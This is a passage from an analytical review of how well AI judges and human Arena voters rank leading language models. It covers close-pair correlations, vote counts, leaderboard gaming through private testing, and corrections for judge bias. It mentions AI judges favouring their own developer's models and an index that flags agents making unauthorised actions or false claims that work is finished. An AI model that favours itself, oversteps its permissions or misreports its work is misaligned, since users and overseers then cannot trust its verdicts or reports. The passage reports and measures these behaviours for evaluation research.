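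Even a perfect judge would do worse on close pairs, because chance decides more of them. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 30% has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.3 points, depending on how strongly the models' results on the same prompts correlate.

If the judge made no mistakes and small true gaps of every size were equally common, the leaderboard would correctly order only 66 to 72% of the model pairs within 2 points of each other, for a correlation of 0.33 to 0.44. The actual correlation is lower, at 0.196, but some of that difference comes from errors in the human ranking and from the voters' use of different prompts.

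The MixEval results also suggest that the judge is only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues describe MixEval as a mixture of existing tests with known answers, yet the correlation for its harder version fell further than Arena-Hard's.

Many of the 46 models in the AlpacaEval analysis, including Vicuna 13B and ChatGLM2 6B, were also weaker than the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The low correlations show that a small gain in score is poor evidence of a better model, but they don't show that the models had become stronger than the judge.

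*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the comparisons on which judges are least consistent often matter least for recovering a ranking. This is reassuring when the ranked models are very unequal. Among the leaders, however, most comparisons are difficult, so the order depends on those difficult comparisons.

### Changing the anchor

Xu, Gaur and colleagues also repeated the AlpacaEval ranking with 20 different anchors, which they sorted into four tiers by human rating. In every tier, the average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.75 for all pairs, but between −0.01 and 0.14 for pairs less than 2 points apart.

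A single anchor can distort a ranking even without an AI judge. In another test, the team took 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked the models using only the votes that involved one chosen anchor. Across ten anchors, the correlation with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58.

These rankings rested on few votes. GPT-4 Turbo appeared in 7,387 votes, about 117 for each possible opponent. But it had the most votes of the ten anchors and the lowest correlation, so having too few votes can't be the whole explanation. It was also the best of the ten at ordering the top quarter of models, as one would expect of a strong anchor.

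WildBench, which combines three anchors, seemed to do much better on close pairs. The paper's appendix lists the scores of 21 models, so readers can count the pairs behind each correlation. The last column shows how each anchor does on the 11 pairs with close combined scores.

| Anchor | All pairs | Close pairs | Number of close pairs | Same order as voters on the 11 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
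| All three combined | 0.900 | 0.455 | 11 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.890 | 0.000 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.852 | −0.333 | 9 | 5, plus one tie |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.852 | −0.429 | 7 | 4 |

The close-pair correlations are not directly comparable because different pairs are close under each anchor. On the same 11 pairs, the combined score gets one more pair right than Claude 3 Haiku alone. Random guessing would get at least 8 of 11 right about 11% of the time.

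Using three anchors also takes three times as many verdicts. To compare strategies with the same number of verdicts, Xu, Gaur and colleagues drew a random anchor for each AlpacaEval prompt from various combinations of tiers. The close-pair correlation stayed between 0.04 and 0.08. WildBench's better result may therefore come from the extra verdicts, or from luck.

### The strongest models in the same data

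If judges failed mainly on models better than themselves, agreement with voters should be worst at the top of the table. The WildBench scores in *The Progress Illusion* show no sign of this. These are the six models with the highest human ratings:

| Model | Human rating | WildBench combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1285 | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1268 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1260 | 28.6 |
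| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 1245 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1227 | 18.7 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1209 | 16.8 |

The two orders are identical, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and voters rated three of the six models above the January version. The exact match was probably partly luck, since less than 0.6 points separate the second model from the fourth. But the combined score made only three mistakes on the 11 close pairs, and all three involved models that voters rated below GPT-4 Turbo.

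The pattern is similar in the AlpacaEval data. For the five top-tier models among the 20 anchors, the uncorrected win rates give the same order as the human ratings. In the second tier, four of the six pairs are reversed, mostly because Yi 34B's win rate is high relative to its human rating.

Comparisons of so few models are imprecise. Reversing a single pair changes Kendall's correlation by 0.20 with five models and 0.13 with six, but by only 0.01 with 20.

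### Close pairs that voters can separate

Human voters also rate some closely matched models as nearly equal, so ranking those pairs incorrectly doesn't show that a judge is poor. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting pairs whose human ratings were similar but had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. They tested 12 judges on 18 models, using the prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

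Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge. When GPT-4o judged responses to AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation was about 0.25 lower for pairs of models rated about 40 points apart than for all pairs.

Sampling error explains little of this when the judge compares every pair directly. When two models' ratings are 40 points apart, voters prefer the higher-rated one 56% of the time. With 805 prompts, a judge that shared the voters' preferences would rank them in the opposite order in fewer than one test in a thousand. For a 20-point gap, that rises to about one test in twenty.

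Most of the extra disagreement must therefore come from the judge's preferences, its errors or the choice of prompts. A model that is slightly better on the voters' own questions may be slightly worse on AlpacaEval's. The exact size of the fall is uncertain for the closest pairs, because the narrowest group contained only about 5% of the 153 pairs that 18 models form.

### When the judge is newer than the contestants

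Han and Kim avoided the difference in prompts by having judges compare the same answers that people had voted on. Their nine contestants were all strong models from the first half of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Two of the five judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were much newer than any contestant.

These two judges agreed with voters less than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did.

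| Judge | Kendall's correlation with voters | Pairs reversed, of 36 | Clear results matching voters, of 23 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 | 7 |

Opus and Sonnet's results are unlikely to be due to a lack of ability. Favouritism may be one cause, as both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine models, while voters ranked it seventh. Arena found in a September 2026 analysis that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. But favouritism towards a judge's own developer can't fully explain the results, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models even more strongly than the Claude judges did.

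Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, although they did not test this. If so, a judge could disagree with voters because it is better at finding mistakes. Luna may also have scored low because it ran with reasoning turned off.

More verdicts would not have fixed the disagreement. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to match the voters' order reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. It took 50 or more human votes to recover that order reliably on eight of the pairs. Opus did not reliably match the voters' order on eight pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

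With only nine models, the rankings alone can't show whether a judge's errors are systematic. Every judge's correlation was within the range that random disagreements would produce. The evidence for systematic preferences comes from the individual verdicts, which show how much more often each judge favoured a developer's models than voters did.

Agreement can also be low on subjective tasks. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, reports that Spearman correlations between AI judges and human panels are typically 0.35 or lower. Several judges often preferred o3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave Llama 3 405B comparatively high marks.

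### A larger test with search systems

Research on search engines includes a larger comparison of top performers. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) studied 75 systems that retrieved passages for the same queries. UMBRELA, a language-model tool, labelled how relevant the passages were, and people labelled the results for 27 of the queries.

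Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every system used the judge's own labels to sort its results. The table gives Kendall's correlations between UMBRELA's rankings and people's rankings.

| Systems compared | Original systems | Systems that use the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
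| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

The judge and the people ordered 24% of pairs differently among the original top 20 systems, or about 46 of 190. The system that UMBRELA ranked first came fifth in the human ranking. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the human ranking, because only 27 queries had human labels.

The simulated systems came much closer to a true ceiling. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels, so the judge's labels could no longer show how far the systems were from satisfying people. A language-model leaderboard could develop the same problem if developers trained their models to produce answers that its judge rates highly.

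The order of the top five was mostly reversed, but that result covers only ten pairs. The human scores of the twelve systems were also close together, so their true order was hard to establish.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually validate AI judges on older systems and then use them to assess newer ones. It cites Ian Soboroff, a search evaluation researcher, who warns that a model that writes the reference labels becomes a ceiling on measured performance. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) treats it as an open question whether AI judges can reliably detect small differences between the best systems.

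### A judge trained on human votes

Results from Arena suggest that a judge can rank close models better if it is trained on voters' preferences. Arena's AutoEval system uses a reward model, which is trained on millions of votes to score answers in line with human choices. Arena reports that this model predicts votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

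Arena trained a version of AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026, then compared its scores with live voting results for more than 40 models released after that date. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 rating points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart. A 15-point gap is small, since at that distance voters prefer the better model only about 52% of the time.

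Many of the tested pairs were probably much further apart, which makes the 90% figure easier to reach. But AutoEval made no mistakes beyond 15 points, so any mistakes above 10 points fell between 10 and 15. AutoEval also used prompts from Arena's own site, which made its task easier than predicting human preferences from a separate set of prompts. For models within 5 points of each other, the confidence intervals from live voting overlap, so there is no reliable human ranking to check the judge against.

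## Do human voters reach a ceiling too?

Human voters can also fail to separate the best models, either because there are too few votes or because people can't tell which answer is better. The largest source of human votes is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

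A user types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena then limits how often a very common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily.

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model with style control to the remaining votes, as on Arena-Hard. It gives less weight to frequent matchups so that heavily tested models don't dominate the calculation. In July 2025, Arena replaced bootstrapped confidence intervals with ones calculated from a formula, which gave nearly the same results with much less computing.

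A 10-point lead means an expected win share of only 51.4%, counting each tie as half a win, so Arena publishes a rank spread next to each model's rank. The spread is the range of positions the model could hold given all the confidence intervals.

### How close the leaders are

In October 2025, four models with ratings from 1441 to 1451 shared first place on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. The tenth model was only 17 points behind the first. The next table shows the top ten on 18 November 2026, from a copy of the board that Arena published with intervals and vote counts.

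| Model | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
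| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

These ratings imply that voters would prefer the first model to the tenth 54% of the time, to the fiftieth 58%, and to the hundredth 62%. Four days later, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 had also entered the top ten, with ratings of 1512 and 1502.

Human voters still notice when models improve. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) with a rating of 1491, 40 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader two months earlier. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was another 40 points above Gemini 3 Pro. If voters had reached a fixed ceiling in 2025, the newer models would have received about the same ratings as the older ones.

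But some newer models score no higher than older ones. Claude Fable 5.2 is level with Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February 2026, although Fable 5.2's median cost per task on Arena is more than three times as high ($0.24 against $0.07). Arena describes the text board as a test of which model is best at everyday chat. If Fable 5.2's advantages are in difficult technical work, most of the board's votes won't reflect them.

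### What more votes can buy

As with prompts, halving a confidence interval takes about four times as many votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's interval is ±10 with 4,273 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon's is ±5 with 20,779. For models of similar strength, the ± value is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes.

By this rule, two models 10 points apart need about 18,500 votes each before their intervals stop overlapping. Models 3 points apart need over 200,000 each, more than any of the top 300 models has received.

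The four leaders of October 2025 show what extra votes can change:

| Model | Rating, October 2025 | Votes | Rating, November 2026 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1451 | 54,137 | 1445 ± 2 | 124,742 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1446 | 21,340 | 1450 ± 3 | 49,366 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 1445 | 6,312 | 1456 ± 3 | 83,310 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1441 | 14,644 | 1445 ± 6 | 14,547 |

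Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now clearly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rating of the four in 2025. The shared first place was therefore justified, because the order was still uncertain. Arena also changed its filters and how it collected votes during the year, so the extra votes may not explain the whole shift.

GPT-4.5 gained no votes, as happens once Arena retires a model, so its interval can no longer shrink much. New models often reach the top before they have many votes, and in the November table the leader has the fewest votes and the widest interval.

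### When voters can't tell which answer is right

Human voters who guess shrink a lead just as a guessing AI judge does. If model A gives a better answer than model B on 60% of prompts, it leads by 70 points when voters always recognise the better answer. If they recognise it on only a tenth of prompts and guess on the rest, the lead falls to 7 points. About 38,000 votes for each model could still confirm that smaller lead.

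Style can put the weaker model ahead when voters can rarely tell which answer is better. Suppose they can tell on a tenth of prompts, and choose the stronger model, A, on 60% of those. On the rest, they choose B 52% of the time because its answers look more polished. A's expected share of the votes is then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 48% = 49.2%, so B ranks first, and more votes only make that wrong ranking look more certain.

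Arena's prompts have no answer key, so the board can't show how often voters are right. In the site's first year, ordinary voters agreed well with expert raters. But models then were much weaker, so this is limited evidence about whether voters can check the answers of today's best models.

Tie rates offer indirect evidence about a ceiling, since one might expect more ties among the newest models if voters increasingly struggled to tell strong answers apart. Ties make up about 24% of the votes for the top eight models, compared with 32% for Claude 3 Opus and 34% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. These rates come from comparing the vote counts on Arena's boards with and without ties.

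A change in how Arena collects votes probably explains some of this fall in the tie rate. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two random models, and it counts only the contests in which the user picks a winner. This lowers the tie rate for recent models even if voters find the answers just as hard to compare. Voters who pick a winner may also be wrong, so fewer ties wouldn't prove that voters had become more accurate.

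Leaving out ties doesn't help separate the leaders. The gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, but the intervals widen by a similar proportion, so the same three models could still be first.

### Harder prompts and expert prompts

Harder prompts might reveal differences between models that everyday questions don't, but limiting a board to them leaves fewer votes. On Arena's board for hard English prompts, eight models could be first. The leader's interval is ±19, based on only 1,022 votes. The ten best models span 24 points, similar to the range on the main text board, so the larger group of possible leaders mostly reflects the shortage of votes.

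Arena added an Expert board in November 2025. It selects prompts for depth of reasoning and specificity, and keeps only 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for the hard category. Arena reports that the board separates models more sharply. But a model with 20,000 votes overall would have about 1,100 on this board and an interval of about ±20, so the gaps between models have to be about four times as wide to make up for the lost votes.

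The word "expert" refers to the prompts, and the filter doesn't test voters. A doctor who asks about a rare drug interaction may judge the answers well, but a patient could ask a similar question without knowing which answer is safe. Arena's sorting of prompts into eight occupational fields, such as law and medicine, has the same limitation.

### How much style affects the votes

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) began publishing rankings that correct for answer length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. Voters had been rewarding presentation enough to change the top of the ranking on hard prompts, where the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first with a version of GPT-4o and raised Llama 3.1 405B to third.

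Style still affects rankings in 2026. On a copy of Arena's text board without the style correction, Muse Wonder was seventh instead of third. A Xiaomi model, apparently MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was eleventh with a rating of 1491, compared with 31st and 1480 on the corrected board. The uncorrected copy seems to be slightly older and includes fewer votes, so style may not account for all of the difference. The board is also so crowded that 11 points can make a difference of 20 places.

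The right correction for style depends on the task. Arena found in August 2025 that style affects votes on search answers differently, so it turned the correction off for its search leaderboard while it studied the effect.

### Private tests and unequal sampling

The top of a human ranking can be wrong even if voters judge well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million contests involving 243 models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

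"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The paper also counted ten private models from Google and seven from Amazon that were tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates a rating, because the highest score is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of their Aya Vision 8B model, which scored 1052 and 1069 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

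LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection that a developer can pick the copy that scored higher by luck. With intervals of about ±21 points, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score on average about 6 points above its true rating.

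The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by 50 to 100 points. LMArena replied that this result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Even 11 points is more than the 10 points that separated the four joint leaders in October 2025.

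New votes reduce this bias, because the developer cannot select them. An 11-point bias would fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. New votes don't remove the advantage of a version that voters really do prefer. LMArena considers it useful for developers to find such versions, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The programmer Simon Willison objects that the practice encourages developers to game the ranking and that the unpublished scores would be useful to the public.

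Llama 4 shows how much tuning for voters can matter. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked ninth in the July 2025 data that LMArena released with its ranking software, 57 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2026, the version Meta released publicly was 118 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the difference comes from style control, which the first list lacks. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released version wasn't tuned for Arena, "so it's further down".

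### Who receives the votes

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with about 3% for models from the startup Reka or the non-profit Allen AI. Over the whole period, Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

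More votes make a rating more precise, but not necessarily higher. The larger concern is that developers can train on the prompts they receive. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

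LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would react the same way. The experiment is stronger evidence about Arena-Hard, where similar training data can raise a score without improving general knowledge. LMArena also said that LMArena shows the best models more often, regardless of which company developed them, to give users a better experience.

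### What Arena changed

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Since September 2025, when it has tested a model anonymously, it has labeled the model's score "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after release. It originally promised this only for developers who tested more than ten versions at once. It also keeps a public list of retired models and gives less weight to matchups that occur often.

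Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows developers to test several private versions of a model. It requires at least 1,000 votes before a rating appears and normally gives public models an equal chance of selection, with exceptions for ranking quality and user experience. Arena still shares the results of private tests only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to limit private tests, for example to three at a time.

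A developer can therefore still choose its best version in private. Readers learn from the preliminary label that this choice biases the first published score, but not how many other versions the developer tried.

### Comparing voters with AI judges

A single human vote is noisy because people want different things from an answer. In Han and Kim's experiment, settling the order of many pairs took fewer verdicts from the cheaper judges than votes from people. But different voters have separate opinions, while repeated runs of one judge mostly give the same one. Averaging therefore removes more of the error from human votes, except where most people share the same bias.

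Some of those shared biases resemble the ones AI judges have. Arena found that voters in the contests it created from ordinary chats favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to, much as AI judges can favour models from their own developer. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, which is possible because it knows which answer had the advantage. It can't correct for a convincing error that nobody has identified.

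AI judges are much cheaper than paid raters. At AlpacaEval's price of $300 for 1,000 human judgements, the 20,000 votes needed for an interval of about ±5 would cost $6,000. At Arena-Hard's price, 20,000 AI verdicts would cost about $400. Arena gives users free access to models in return for votes, but a small laboratory can't easily attract enough users to do the same.

Human voters and AI judges are each better at checking some difficult answers. The person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted and can try out the code or advice they receive. An AI judge can read a long proof in seconds and may notice a mistake that few voters would understand. An organiser can also replace the judge with a stronger one, but voters' ability to check such proofs is unlikely to improve as fast as the models do.

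Human votes have the advantage over long periods because nobody has to replace the voters when a new model comes out. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed between December 2025, when it was 40 points, and November 2026, when it was 41. But the public's questions change, while an AI-judged leaderboard can keep its prompts fixed. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

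### Scoring agents by what happens

Votes are less useful for agents, which may carry out dozens of steps before a user sees the result. Agent Arena therefore measures what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the files, expresses disapproval or asks the agent to try again. These signals come from people doing their own work, but an error the user doesn't notice may not show up in them.

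The AI judge that Arena introduced for Bash commands in October 2026 looks at steps most users would never inspect. For each command, it considers the purpose, the outcome, the cause of any error and whether the agent fixed the error within the same command. The score therefore depends on the judge understanding what the agent was trying to do, which may become harder as agents improve.

Arena also opened an Alignment Index in October 2026, which checks agent sessions for unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims that work is finished. User approval is a particularly poor measure of false claims about finished work, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to complain.

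## Which repairs have been tested

Researchers have tried several ways to make AI judges more reliable, including correcting their scores with human labels, retraining, and linking an old judge's scale to a new one's. Only the tests of the first two clearly included models stronger than the judge. The other tests used weaker models or did not rank models.

### Correcting scores with human labels

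An uncorrected judge can rank stronger contestants in reverse order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for yes-or-no questions scored against the judge's own answers. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Contestant A is right on those 80 and 15 more, and B is right on those 80 and 10 more. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, while each wrong answer matches the judge's and counts as correct, so A scores 85 and B scores 90.

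Human labels can remove such a bias. The judge marks a large number of a contestant's answers, and people also mark a small random sample. Then

corrected score = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample

For example, if the judge accepts 82% of the unlabelled answers and 81% of the labelled sample, while people accept 89% of that sample, the correction is 8 points and the corrected score is 90%. With enough labels, the corrected scores put the models in their true order.

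The judge's contribution is to reduce the number of labels needed. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased method gives

labels needed with the judge = (1 − r²) × labels needed without it

where r is the correlation between the human marks and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge marks a contestant's answers correctly no more often than the contestant answers correctly. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels.

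To see why, suppose a contestant fails on 10% of prompts and a judge misgrades 10% of the contestant's answers. People can estimate the contestant's score directly by counting its failures, or they can count the judge's errors and correct the judge's score. Both methods measure a 10% rate from the same sample, so they are about equally precise. At best, the two estimates have independent errors, and averaging them halves the variance, as doubling the number of labels would.

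The next table shows how many labels it takes to measure the score of a 90% accurate contestant to within 2 points, with 95% confidence. The counts apply when the judge is equally reliable on correct and incorrect answers.

| Judge's accuracy on the contestant's answers | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| No judge | 864 |
| 80% | 719 |
| 90% | 527 |
| 95% | 341 |
| 99% | 89 |

A judge's bias can differ for each model, so each model needs its own labelled sample on open-ended tasks. For 20 models, a 90% accurate judge would reduce the total number of labels needed from about 17,300 to 10,500.

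Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU. The evaluated models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the judges included the weaker GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Using a judge saved less than half of the labels except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but Llama 3.1 405B still saved less than half when it judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

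A judge can save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it is judging, the maximum saving rises from twofold to fourfold.

### Assuming bounds on the judge's errors

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the judge's error rates and the contestant's failure rate together, using the human labels to restrict each error rate to a plausible range. If people find 20 failures in a sample and the judge caught 16 of them, the method assumes that the judge catches between about 67% and 87% of all failures. It sets a similar range for the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags, then looks for the combination of rates that best fits all the marks.

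The ranges help most when labels are scarce, because they rule out implausible solutions. But if a true error rate lies outside its range, the estimate is biased, and more verdicts from the judge don't remove the bias. For a contestant that fails only 5% of the time, a small mistake in the assumed rate of wrongly flagged answers shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the rate of failures caught. The strongest contestants fail least often, so their scores depend heavily on an accurate range for wrongly flagged answers.

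The twofold limit applies only to unbiased methods, so this method could in principle exceed it. In tests, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with rival methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. The reduction reached about 30% when the method estimated separate error rates for answers where the judge had higher and lower confidence.

These judges were much larger than the models they assessed. Llama 3.1 8B judged a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged Alpaca 7B. The tests also measured one model's failure rate at a time, so they do not show whether the method would correctly rank models of similar quality.

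### Panels of judges

A panel of judges can cancel out errors that its members do not share, such as each judge's preference for its own developer's models. Shared errors remain. If r is the average correlation between the errors of k judges, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6.

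All nine judges on a panel gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar test sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an organiser needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, so a panel may still be safer than picking one judge without them. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

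Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 answer pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
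| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding small models to the six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information but raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. The three leading judges from different companies still did better on their own. On a set of safety questions, where the leading judges were much less accurate, the panel of eleven was the best of the four.

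A leaderboard that counts every panel vote as separate evidence will be overconfident. In repeated samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they counted all votes separately, but 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Asking one judge repeatedly has the same weakness, and Yang and colleagues found it adds little when its errors are correlated.

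Neither panel study ranked models, so neither shows how well a panel would order models stronger than its members. The limit on how many labels a judge can save would also apply to a panel, because the proof covers any imperfect judge.

### Retraining judges on newer answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* also tested the reverse case in its olympiad-mathematics experiment, where judges trained on answers from newer, stronger models marked answers from older, weaker ones. Singh and colleagues trained three small models as judges, using three methods for each.

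When tested on the stronger models' answers, judges trained on the weaker models' answers were 4.1 points less accurate than judges trained on the stronger models' answers, averaged over the nine combinations. When tested on the weaker models' answers, judges trained on the stronger models' answers were only 1.1 points less accurate than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. Judging future models is therefore harder than judging past ones, and an organiser who retrains a judge on new answers loses little accuracy on the old ones.

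The organiser can continue training an existing judge instead of training a new one. When Singh and colleagues continued training the three old judges on new answers, two came within a point of the judges trained only on new answers, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

This test included contestants stronger than the judge. Llama 3.1 8B, which became one of the judges, solved 23% of the problems in a single attempt on average, while the best contestant, Llama 3.3 70B, solved 50%. But the training labels came from an answer key. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a team would need human verdicts instead, such as the votes Arena uses to train AutoEval. Most of the judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, in one case by 10 points.

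### Reference answers and rubrics

GPT-5 mini accurately graded the leading models' answers in the Omni-MATH audit using reference answers. But a judge has to grade by the reference even when its own answer differs.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. The judges had to mark answers only by whether they matched the new reference. Half of the answers did, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for science questions where the replacement was a random answer of the same type:

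| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement the judge believed, the drop nearly disappeared. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

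The same habit could hurt a contestant stronger than the judge if the contestant and the reference are both right about something the judge gets wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since many of the random references were absurd. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1%. Lee and colleagues also generated the answers to fit the references, so they did not test the judges on stronger contestants.

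Little evidence shows whether better rubrics, or lists of marking criteria, make judges more accurate. When Song and colleagues had judges write criteria based on subject knowledge, the correlation between judges rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, but fell by 0.06 for literature. Shared professional standards may explain the increases, but greater agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy. Both models being compared in this test were also weaker than the judges.

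Expert notes can also mislead a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave judges short notes based on flaws that human reviewers had found in research proposals. Judges lowered their marks for sound proposals even when the notes belonged to a different proposal. The effect was about three times as large for Qwen 3.5 as for its successor, Qwen 3.6.

### Linking the scales of two judges

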